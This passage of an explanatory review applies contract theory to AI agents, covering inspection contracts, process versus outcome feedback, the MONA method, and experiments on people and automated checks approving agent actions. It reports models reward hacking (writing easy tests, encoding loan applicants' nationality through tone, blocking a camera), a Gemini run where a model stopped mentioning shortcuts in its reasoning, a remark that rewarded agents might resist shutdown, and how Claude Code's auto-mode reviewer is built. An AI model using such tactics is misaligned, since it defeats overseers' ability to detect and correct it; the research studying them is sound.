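Saig and colleagues return to the provider that may be using a cheap model. In their theory, the customer first sees a rough signal of quality and then decides whether to pay for a better one. *Clause for Concern*, an earlier version by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of generated code. Checking whether the code compiles costs almost nothing, while hiring a skilled person to inspect it costs money. Both checks examine the output, so the contract is still outcome-based.

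The contract specifies which signals lead to an inspection and what the provider receives in each case. No payment can be negative, so the provider has limited liability. Inspection can use up the whole benefit of a deal. For example, suppose a good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces work worth 2 to the customer, while a bad one costs nothing and produces nothing of value. The rough signal is useless, and an inspection that reveals the quality costs 1. To get good work, the customer has to spend 1 on inspection and 1 on the provider, which equals the full value of the work.

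Saig and colleagues prove that, when inspection costs money, there is generally no best contract based on random inspection, because a rarer check with a larger payment is always cheaper. In the earlier bonus example, the principal checked one job in ten and paid 30 for verified work. For the same expected pay, a customer could check one job in a thousand and pay 3,000, or one in a million and pay 3 million. No real customer could promise such sums. Saig and colleagues also show that a best contract does exist if the customer can't commit in advance to a probability of inspection, or if inspection can never increase the payment.

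They then calculated contracts from existing test results. One case used ratings of answers from three older OpenAI models. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and an inspection compared the answer with one from another model. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only short answers, paying $0.47 for a short answer that won the comparison, nothing for one that lost, and $0.03 for a long answer. The customer gained $1.00 per answer on average, 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective inspection.

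That figure depends on the assumption that a winning answer is worth $2. No provider worked under the contract, and in the calculation the provider can only choose among the three models. A real provider could also tell a cheap model to write shorter answers, which would change what length indicates about quality.

The other case used coding tasks, with two software tests as the first signal and eight more as the inspection. When tests were cheap, the best contract called for running the other eight after the code had passed both initial tests. At a higher price, it called for them only after the code had failed both, presumably because a good model seldom fails both, and at a still higher price, never. The best time to inspect depends on the cost of inspection, and it isn't always after a bad first signal.

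### Stopping a job halfway

*The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies a principal who can see how a job stands at its midpoint. The paper is about delegation in general, but one of its contracts resembles a veto. The principal can either pay the agent for reaching a good midpoint or end the job at a bad one.

In their example of ending a job, an employer gains 10 if a task succeeds. Careful early work costs the worker 8 and puts the task on track 99 percent of the time, and a task that is on track always succeeds. If the worker skips the early work, the task will be off track at the midpoint, but the worker can then attempt a rescue that costs 4 and succeeds 60 percent of the time.

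If the employer pays only for success, the worker prefers to skip the early work and attempt the rescue. To change that, the employer would have to pay about 10.20 for success, which is more than success is worth. Its best option is to pay 8, accept the rescue and earn 1.2 on average. If the employer can instead end any job off track at the midpoint, the worker can no longer count on a rescue. A payment of 8.2 is then enough to get careful early work, and average profit rises to about 1.8.

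Whether midpoint information helps depends on what it reveals:

| What the midpoint reveals | Paying for a good midpoint | Ending the job at a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the final result won't also reveal | No gain | No gain |
| How promising the job is, but nothing about the agent's early choice | No gain | Can help |
| The agent's early choice | Can help | Can help |

Neither contract is always better than the other. Ending the job has two benefits: it deters careless early work, and it saves the principal from continuing with an unpromising job. Deterrence works in the example because the worker wants the 8.2. A user who stops a running AI agent can count only on the second benefit, unless training has given the agent some reason to avoid being stopped.

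The table's first row also may not hold when an agent can do damage. In Zhang and Fang's examples, the worst outcome is worth zero. If an agent might delete a customer database in the second half of a job, stopping it can be worthwhile even though the final result would have revealed the same mistake. Their principal also observes the midpoint accurately and at no cost, while a person reviewing a long coding job spends time and can miss mistakes. Refusing a step usually doesn't end the job, because the agent can try another route.

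### Promising a bonus to a model

All these contracts assume that the agent responds to what it is promised. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen say that it is unclear whether AI agents do, and that this depends on how developers trained them. Su tested whether they do in November 2026 with 60 tasks that a program could check, covering scheduling, tables, questions about documents, and planning. Su ran each task under four conditions, for 240 runs in all.

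Half of the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half used a prompt stating that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, half of the runs used one inexpensive model with a single attempt. The rest gave the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more room to reason, and allowed one retry with feedback after any failure.

| | Neutral prompt | Bonus prompt |
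|---|---|---|
| Inexpensive model, one attempt | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| More resources and a retry | 100% | 100% |

The promised bonus had no detectable effect. The difference between 90.0 and 86.7 percent is small enough that it would often arise by chance (p = 0.62). The additional resources raised success from 90 to 100 percent under the neutral prompt (p = 0.032), but cost 4.8 times as much. Su calculates that the more expensive arrangement would have been better value only if the cheaper model had succeeded less than 21 percent of the time.

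Only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for improvement, and each ran once per condition. The inexpensive model solved 60 percent of them with the neutral prompt and 53 percent with the bonus prompt. An effect of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed in so few tasks. The bonus also existed only in the prompt, since the model had no way to receive one.

The gain from additional resources also does not show that agents respond to incentives. Su's definition requires an incentive to depend on verified results, but the experiment assigned the stronger model to tasks according to their value, not as a reward for good work. The experiment shows that a more capable setup does better, which is consistent with Kolt's point about competence. Su also ran a simulation in which rewards based on past results improved performance, but the simulated agents chose their effort using a formula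 that included those rewards.

Su proposes giving long-running agents more computing time and authority as they build up a good record. If an agent did come to act on such rewards, it would have something to lose from being switched off. Su acknowledges that a capable agent could learn to keep itself running, and therefore wants the principal to be able to reset it easily at any time.

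## Training experiments: grading each step or grading the result

A bonus promised in a prompt had no detectable effect on the agents in Su's experiment, but a reward used in training does change a model. Developers therefore face a choice like the shop owner's, between grading the model's steps (process feedback) and grading its final result (outcome feedback). Researchers first compared the two on math problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can check each line of the working.

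### One problem, graded both ways

Suppose a train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:10, and a model has to work out how long the journey takes. The right answer is 90 minutes. Here are two attempts, both with mistakes:

| | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: from 9:40 to 10:00 | 30 minutes (wrong) | 20 minutes |
| Step 2: from 10:00 to 11:10 | 60 minutes (wrong) | 70 minutes |
| Step 3: add them up | 30 + 60 = 90 | 20 + 70 = 80 (wrong) |
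| Outcome feedback | Correct | Incorrect |
| Process feedback | Incorrect from step 1 | Steps 1 and 2 correct, step 3 incorrect |

Outcome feedback rewards every step in Attempt A, including two mistakes, so training makes those mistakes more likely. It also discourages every step in Attempt B, including two correct ones. Much of this averages out over thousands of attempts, because correct steps lead to correct answers more often than mistakes do. But outcome feedback never corrects a mistake that reliably leads to the right answer.

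Process feedback would catch both mistakes in Attempt A, but it takes more work because a person or another model has to read every step. For outcome feedback, a program can compare the answer with an answer key.

A developer can use either kind of feedback directly as the training reward, or use it to train a reward model that predicts the grade of new work. The reward model can then supply the training reward or pick the best of several finished answers. Picking answers does not change the model that wrote them, so an experiment that tests only this use can't show what a model would learn from the feedback.

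### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. For outcome feedback, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. They also had annotators mark the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions, and used these marks to train a reward model that grades steps.

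They then measured how often the final answer was wrong on 1,319 test problems. Annotators also read 200 solutions with *correct* answers from each version of the model to count how many contained a wrong step. In every row below, the model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

| Model learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
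|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | Reward model that learned from answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model that learned from answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model that learned from steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of feedback gave similar final answers, but with outcome feedback more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 12.4 percent, for example, would be 2.1 percent if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8 percent if one annotator was enough.

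Feedback on final answers can also teach a reward model to judge individual steps. The reward model that learned only from final answers had to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly. Its predictions agreed more closely with the annotators' step grades than with the final-answer grades it had learned from. This makes sense if the reward model is trained on many attempts. An attempt that counts 9:40 to 10:00 as 30 minutes usually ends in a wrong answer, so the reward model learns to mark that step down even in Attempt A, which reached the right answer by luck.

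Uesato and colleagues then trained the outcome-only model on this reward model's scores instead of the answer key. Its reasoning errors fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent, although nobody had graded its steps. The researchers caution that the effect may be specific to these problems.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more feedback. Their annotators graded about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A single doubtful step can therefore lower the score sharply. A ten-step solution with 95 percent for every step scores about 60 percent, but only about 13 percent if one of those steps drops to 20 percent.

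The step-based reward model selected a correct answer from many solutions on 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, more than a reward model trained on final answers. It also did better on 234 questions from science and math exams published after the model's training data was collected. It selected correct answers to 72.9 percent of them, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-based model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

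These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-based model replaced the human annotators. It graded the same solutions in two ways, step by step and with a single grade for the whole solution. A third set of grades came from checking the final answer.

Step grades produced the best reward model at every amount of training data. Whole-solution verdicts came second, ahead of answer checking, because the large model giving the verdicts could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Answer checking accepts those solutions, and when a solution fails, it doesn't show where the mistake is.

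Lightman and colleagues' results look different from those of Uesato and colleagues, who found that both kinds of feedback led to similarly accurate final answers. The stronger model, the harder problems or the larger amount of feedback could each explain the difference, and neither paper separates their effects. Lightman and colleagues also judged the chosen solutions only by their final answers, and they did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their work therefore supports using step grades to choose among answers, but it leaves open whether step grades are the better training reward.

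### Why DeepSeek rewarded results

When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, it rewarded correct final answers and did not use a model to grade the steps. It gave three reasons in its 2025 paper. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, they are hard to check, because automatic grades may be poor and human grading is too slow to scale up. Third, a model trained on another model's step grades will learn to exploit them, and retraining the grader takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek did accept that step-grading models are good at choosing among finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested.

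Eisenhardt's conditions would have led to the same choice. Task programmability was low because nobody could write down the right steps in advance, and outcome measurability was high because a program could easily check the answers.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that training on outcome feedback need not require far more data than training on step-by-step feedback. This is true even though, when an agent fails after 50 steps, it is hard to tell from a single grade which step caused the failure.

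The idea is similar to working out prices from receipts that show only totals. If bread and milk cost $5, bread and eggs $6, and milk and eggs $7, then bread costs $2, milk $3 and eggs $4. In the same way, a program can look for step rewards that add up to the recorded total for each trajectory, then train an agent on these estimates as if someone had graded every step.

The method works only if each combination of situation and action that matters for the new agent appears reasonably often in the recorded trajectories. The trajectories do not have to contain the new agent's whole sequence of actions.

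Suppose a job consists of ten choices between left and right, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. The recorded agent chose by flipping a coin. A new agent that always goes left follows a sequence that appears in only one of every 1,024 recorded runs. But at each step, half of the recorded runs went left, so the records contain plenty of evidence about every choice the new agent makes.

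In the theorem, the error in predicting an agent's total reward is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps and n is the number of recorded trajectories. C measures coverage, as the largest factor by which the new agent favors any action in any situation compared with the records. In the example it is 2, while the same measure for whole sequences is 1,024. |R| is the number of reward rules under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Because of the 3/2 power, a job twice as long needs eight times as many trajectories for the same guarantee, other things being equal.

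Coverage is harder to achieve for a language model than the example suggests. The model's input includes everything that has happened so far, so each different history is strictly a new situation, and C can be as large for single steps as for whole sequences. Outcome feedback would still not be much worse than process feedback, but both could require an enormous amount of data unless the model can generalize across similar histories.

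Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training methods rather than from a basic lack of information in outcome feedback. Their conclusion is about how much data is needed to maximize a given reward, so it doesn't address the faulty reasoning that Uesato and colleagues found. If the final reward doesn't depend on how the model got its answer, the step rewards recovered from it won't either.

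### When step rewards lead to the best result

A developer who has good step grades faces the opposite problem, because an agent that collects the most step rewards may not achieve the best final result. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when it will. At every point in a job, every action that is best for the step rewards must also be best for the final result. In symbols, for every history h,

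A_step(h) ⊆ A_outcome(h)

where each A is the set of best actions under that kind of reward. An action counts as best for the step rewards if it leads to the highest *total* from that point on, so its own immediate score may be low.

Suppose a repair agent can either run a quick test or read the manual first. The test earns a step reward of 0.3 and nothing afterward. Reading the manual earns nothing now but leads to a reward of 0.8 at the next step and to a better repair. If training counts only the immediate reward, the agent will run the test, and the condition fails. If training counts later rewards in full, the agent will read the manual. If training counts the next step's reward at a fraction β of its value, the agent will read the manual when 0.8β > 0.3, or β > 0.375.

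Wu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks that had to guess a hidden target. Before guessing, a network could consult tools that gave unreliable evidence, but it incurred a penalty for doing so. The researchers chose this task because they could calculate the best strategy. Networks that learned from final results came close to that strategy, while those that learned from immediate progress at each step behaved more like a planner that looks only one step ahead.

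As the researchers then gradually increased β, the networks switched from one-step planning to something closer to the best strategy when β was between 0.5 and 0.7. Violations of the ordering condition on the test cases disappeared when β was between 0.90 and 0.95, and performance hardly changed after that. A small language model that read plain-English descriptions of the tools showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards. The researchers wrote the grading rule by hand in all these tests, so the results don't show how much error in a learned grader an agent can tolerate.

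One way to satisfy the condition is to reward each change in the agent's estimated chance of success. If that chance rises from 40 to 60 percent, falls to 50 and then reaches 100, the step rewards are +20, −10 and +50. They add up to 60, the difference between the end and the start, and any other route between the same two points would earn the same total. The agent therefore gains nothing from a detour that only looks like progress. If it were rewarded for the *level* of its chances at every step, it could earn more by spending time in promising situations. Jia and colleagues similarly prove that it is safe to reward an action for how much it improves on the agent's usual behavior, while rewarding the final result expected after each action can mislead.

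### Grading the steps of a tool-using agent

An agent's steps can be harder to grade than lines of arithmetic, because a web search that finds nothing may still have been worth trying. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and models can grade such steps in *AgentProcessBench*. They collected 1,000 runs by agents built on five models, covering question answering, web research, software tools and customer service. Experts marked each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. Later steps that depended on a mistake also counted as harmful until the agent corrected it.

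| Type of task | Harmful steps in successful runs | Helpful steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several sources | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Web research | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| Software tools | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| Customer service | 8.0% | 47.3% |

Training on results alone would encourage the steps in the middle column and discourage those in the right column, at least in any single run. In the software tasks, nearly two-thirds of the steps in failed runs were helpful.

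Two experts working separately gave the same grade to 89.1 percent of steps. Both could see grades suggested by three AI models, which may have increased their agreement. A different group regraded 100 runs without the suggestions and agreed with the final grades on 84 percent of steps.

The best of the 20 models tested, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the experts' grades on 81.6 percent of steps. But it correctly identified the first harmful step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8 percent of runs. The models tended to grade too generously and had particular trouble with neutral steps, since the value of a search often becomes clear only later. The models date from around the beginning of 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

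The study also suggests how an agent could exploit step grades. The smallest agent completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of helpful steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and had less time to make more mistakes. A developer who rewarded the average step grade would therefore encourage agents to give up early.

Step grades were more useful when combined with a judgment of the result. Fan and colleagues had models choose among eight attempts at each web research task. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode chose correctly 56.6 percent of the time when it judged whether each attempt seemed successful, 54.7 percent when it compared the share of helpful steps, and 64.2 percent when it first filtered for apparent success and then compared the steps. These percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, so the improvement over judging success alone is probably four tasks, but the combination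 also did better than that method with each of the other four models.

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, combine the two signals during training. They start from a common method called GRPO, in which an agent attempts the same task several times. Each attempt gets credit A according to how far its result is above or below the group's average, and every step in the attempt gets the same credit. The new method gives step t the credit

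A · w_t

where the weights w_t are positive and average 1 over the attempt. The result still decides whether an attempt gains or loses credit, while the weights decide how its steps share the gain or loss. If a successful attempt has A = 1, three steps might receive 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. In a failed attempt with A = −1, a well-chosen step might lose 0.7 and a poor one 1.3.

To set the weights, another model reads the successful attempts and extracts advice that also applies to the attempt under review. The method then measures how much more likely the agent would have been to take each action if it had read this advice. Actions that the advice makes more likely get more credit, or less blame.

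Across three sets of tasks and three small models, the method scored 10.6 points higher than GRPO on average. On simulated household tasks, one model's success rate rose from 74.2 to 86.3 percent. Training the same model on the advice alone, without the results, gave a success rate of 28.1 percent. The comparison with rival methods is less certain because Yang and colleagues leave two of the method's settings blank and report identical scores for one rival on two different models in two of the three sets of tasks.

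Because the weights are always positive, every step in an above-average attempt still gains credit. If the refund agent skips an identity check and the refund goes through, the step where it skipped the check may gain less credit than the others, but training still encourages it. Combining the signals this way makes better use of the result as a measure, but does little to stop the agent from exploiting that measure.

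### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

Some forms of reward hacking take several steps. An agent may do something that looks harmless, such as writing an easy test, and exploit it later. An overseer who sees the easy test may not realize what it is for. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that removes the agent's reason to set up such a scheme, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

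In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here γ determines how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts off everything after the first term and adds an overseer's forecast:

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

For an action a in situation s, r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the job. The overseer judges this without seeing what the action led to, so an agent that writes an easy test gets no extra reward when the test later lets bad code pass.

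Xi and colleagues also grade individual steps, but by the results that follow, whereas in MONA the overseer grades each step by whether it looks like good conduct.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the third, a simple program moved blocks around a grid and earned a point for pushing one into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in.

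| Environment | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Easy tests and code that passed them without solving the problem | Better tests and code that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
| Loan applications | Decisions that depended on nationality, without mentioning it | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Camera and blocks | Blocking the camera, then pushing in both blocks | Pushing in one block |

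In the loan and coding tasks, both methods used the same grades and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the reward at the second step. Averaged over ten training runs, MONA's code scored lower than the other method's on the tests the agent wrote for itself, but higher on the separate tests.

The researchers designed the loan data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model came to score higher than it could have without knowing nationality, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others, and to use that tone when making the decision. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced this model's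 performance but did not affect the performance of the model trained with MONA.

In the camera environment, the agent lost 0.01 points per move. It earned 1 point for pushing in one block, and could earn 2 by blocking the camera, so cheating scored higher unless it took at least 100 extra moves. Programs that planned further ahead set up the cheat, but a program that planned only one move ahead, guided by the overseer's forecast, never did. The forecast didn't have to be perfect, but when it was very noisy, the program had to plan several moves ahead to complete the task at all.

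Grading each step did not prevent cheating in the loan task when the grade depended on the step's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by replacing the overseer's forecast with an actual result. They passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model, which decided on the loan, and they graded the rewriting step by the quality of that decision. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to it.

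### What MONA gives up

MONA stops an agent from learning strategies that the overseer can't follow, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have played it. Prendergast's construction company has the same problem in Armenia, where headquarters can't recognize the right decision even when it sees it.

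MONA will therefore usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Its step rewards need not meet the ordering condition, which requires them to favor the actions that maximize the final measure. This is a disadvantage when the measure is accurate. In the loan task, however, maximizing the measure meant discriminating by nationality, which MONA was meant to prevent. Step rewards that meet the ordering condition lead to the same behavior as the outcome reward, including any cheating that the outcome reward encourages.

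The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could read its tests and write code that returned the expected answer to each one. It could also try to persuade the overseer that a bad action is a good idea, because the overseer's approval is still part of its reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step the largest piece of work that the overseer can judge accurately. Their experiments didn't test how accurately people judge an agent's steps.

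They also did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough. Their tests with language models involved only two steps, so it remains uncertain how much MONA would reduce performance on a long job, or whether a real overseer could forecast well enough to guide one.

### When the penalty falls on the words

The loan monitor checked whether the model *mentioned* nationality and found that it almost never did, even though nationality was driving the decisions. Google encountered a similar gap in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty for shortcuts that was meant to apply to the model's solutions but accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before each solution.

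Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measured the effect, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged this model by its written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the features that go with them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. This is a rough estimate, because the features are a sign of shortcuts, not a direct count.

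In a comparable Google run, the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google uses the case to illustrate why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

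The loan experiment also had an accident, but with a different result. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still used nationality without mentioning it. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before this training began. A model can therefore leave a shortcut unmentioned because of an existing habit, as well as because training penalized mentioning it.

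In both cases the grade applied to the agent's account of its conduct instead of the conduct itself. The two can differ because an agent can change what it writes without changing what it does. A related problem appears in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, where an agent improves the part of the job that the principal measures and neglects the rest.

The Google run also shows a limit to Holmström's informativeness principle, under which a contract should use any signal that adds information about the agent's action. The principle assumes that the link between the action and the signal is fixed. At the start of the run, the written reasoning was a useful signal because it mentioned almost nine out of ten of the model's shortcuts. Once training penalized those mentions, the reasoning became a worse guide to what the model was doing. A developer who wants fewer shortcuts has to find them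 in the solutions, for example by running the code on tests the model has never seen. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward can keep it informative for longer.

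## Experiments with people who approve AI agents' actions

MONA and step-level approval both depend on an overseer who can tell a good step from a bad one. In step-level approval, observing the agent takes a person's time and attention. Several experiments have measured how many bad actions people catch when they approve an agent's steps.

### One dangerous command in each session

The largest experiment involved Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approve nearly all of these requests, but that doesn't show whether they read them, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test that compared people against "auto mode", an automated check that answers the requests instead.

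Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but weren't told which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

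The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

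Using both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too. In terms of Holmström's informativeness principle, the testers' decisions added very little information to auto mode's.

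Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation for the decline, but it can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

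The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. The files weren't theirs, and people in a study may assume that the organizers won't let them do real harm. But they may also have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them, so the rate in a real company could be quite different from 13.6 percent.

The experiment also tested only one type of danger, a command that was plainly harmful as written. A program that reads commands should do well on such commands, so the result is a poor guide to how well it would catch harm that isn't visible in any single command. The published comparison also leaves out how often the testers and auto mode refused safe commands in the same sessions. A full comparison would need those figures, because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent.

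Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product. A week after publishing the results, it made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Willison (2026), a software developer, agreed in a blog post that people tire of confirming actions, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. The main experiment would also benefit from independent replication, although the bias would have to be very large to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points.

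### How the automated check works

Auto mode doesn't examine everything an agent does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of review:

| Action | Review |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | None, because these actions can't change anything |
| Editing files inside the project | None, because the user can inspect and undo the edits later |
| Anything else, such as running commands or fetching web pages | A separate language model allows or blocks the action |

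Users can add their own rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that forbids an action or requires asking the user takes effect before the reviewing model sees the action. Auto mode ignores rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, since these would bypass the model's review.

The reviewing model works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block if in doubt. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' own sessions, this stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. The model then reconsiders each flagged action, reasoning before it decides, which cut the false alarm rate to 0.4 percent. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

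The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't influence the review in favor of a bad action, and the model would judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said." Tool output is a risk because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or a file.

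Auto mode is therefore still behavior-based oversight. Before there is any result to judge, the model compares a proposed action with the user's request and with more than twenty rules about conduct, such as not turning off logs or mass-deleting stored data. Having a machine review actions takes less human effort and removes fatigue, but a single action contains no more information than it did before.

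The check did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to clean up a set of proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

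Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reads every request, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice depends on people reading much more carefully than the typical tester in Anthropic's experiment did.

### Asking less often

If people stop reading an agent's requests because it asks too often, asking less often should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of handling requests. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the participants' assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

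One group of participants approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participants. The remaining participants set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
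|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per participant, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The automated review referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. The review could only allow an action or refer it to a person, whereas auto mode can block one. Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 did not improve decisions, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

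Participants decided little in advance, because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan did not test this. The 67 percent approval rate excludes actions covered by a "never" rule, so it isn't quite comparable with the other groups' rates. The blocking rates count every unrequested action, and the group with rules still had the lowest rate. The difference between using rules and approving every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between using rules and automated review did not.

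Low programmability helps explain why so many people chose "ask". Three of the four categories contained both required and unrequested actions, so "never" would have blocked useful work and "allow" would have let unwanted actions through. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked only unrequested actions, but participants couldn't have known that when they wrote their rules, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never".

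Participants seem to have read the requests. Those who had to decide on every action allowed 88 percent of unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent of unrequested public posts about the user's trip. They may have approved the call because it looked useful, and some might have wanted it in real life. The requests were also in plain language and involved no real money or data. For these reasons, the 60 percent blocking rate is hard to compare with the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment, where the danger was a single command in a long coding session.

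### What a single request leaves out

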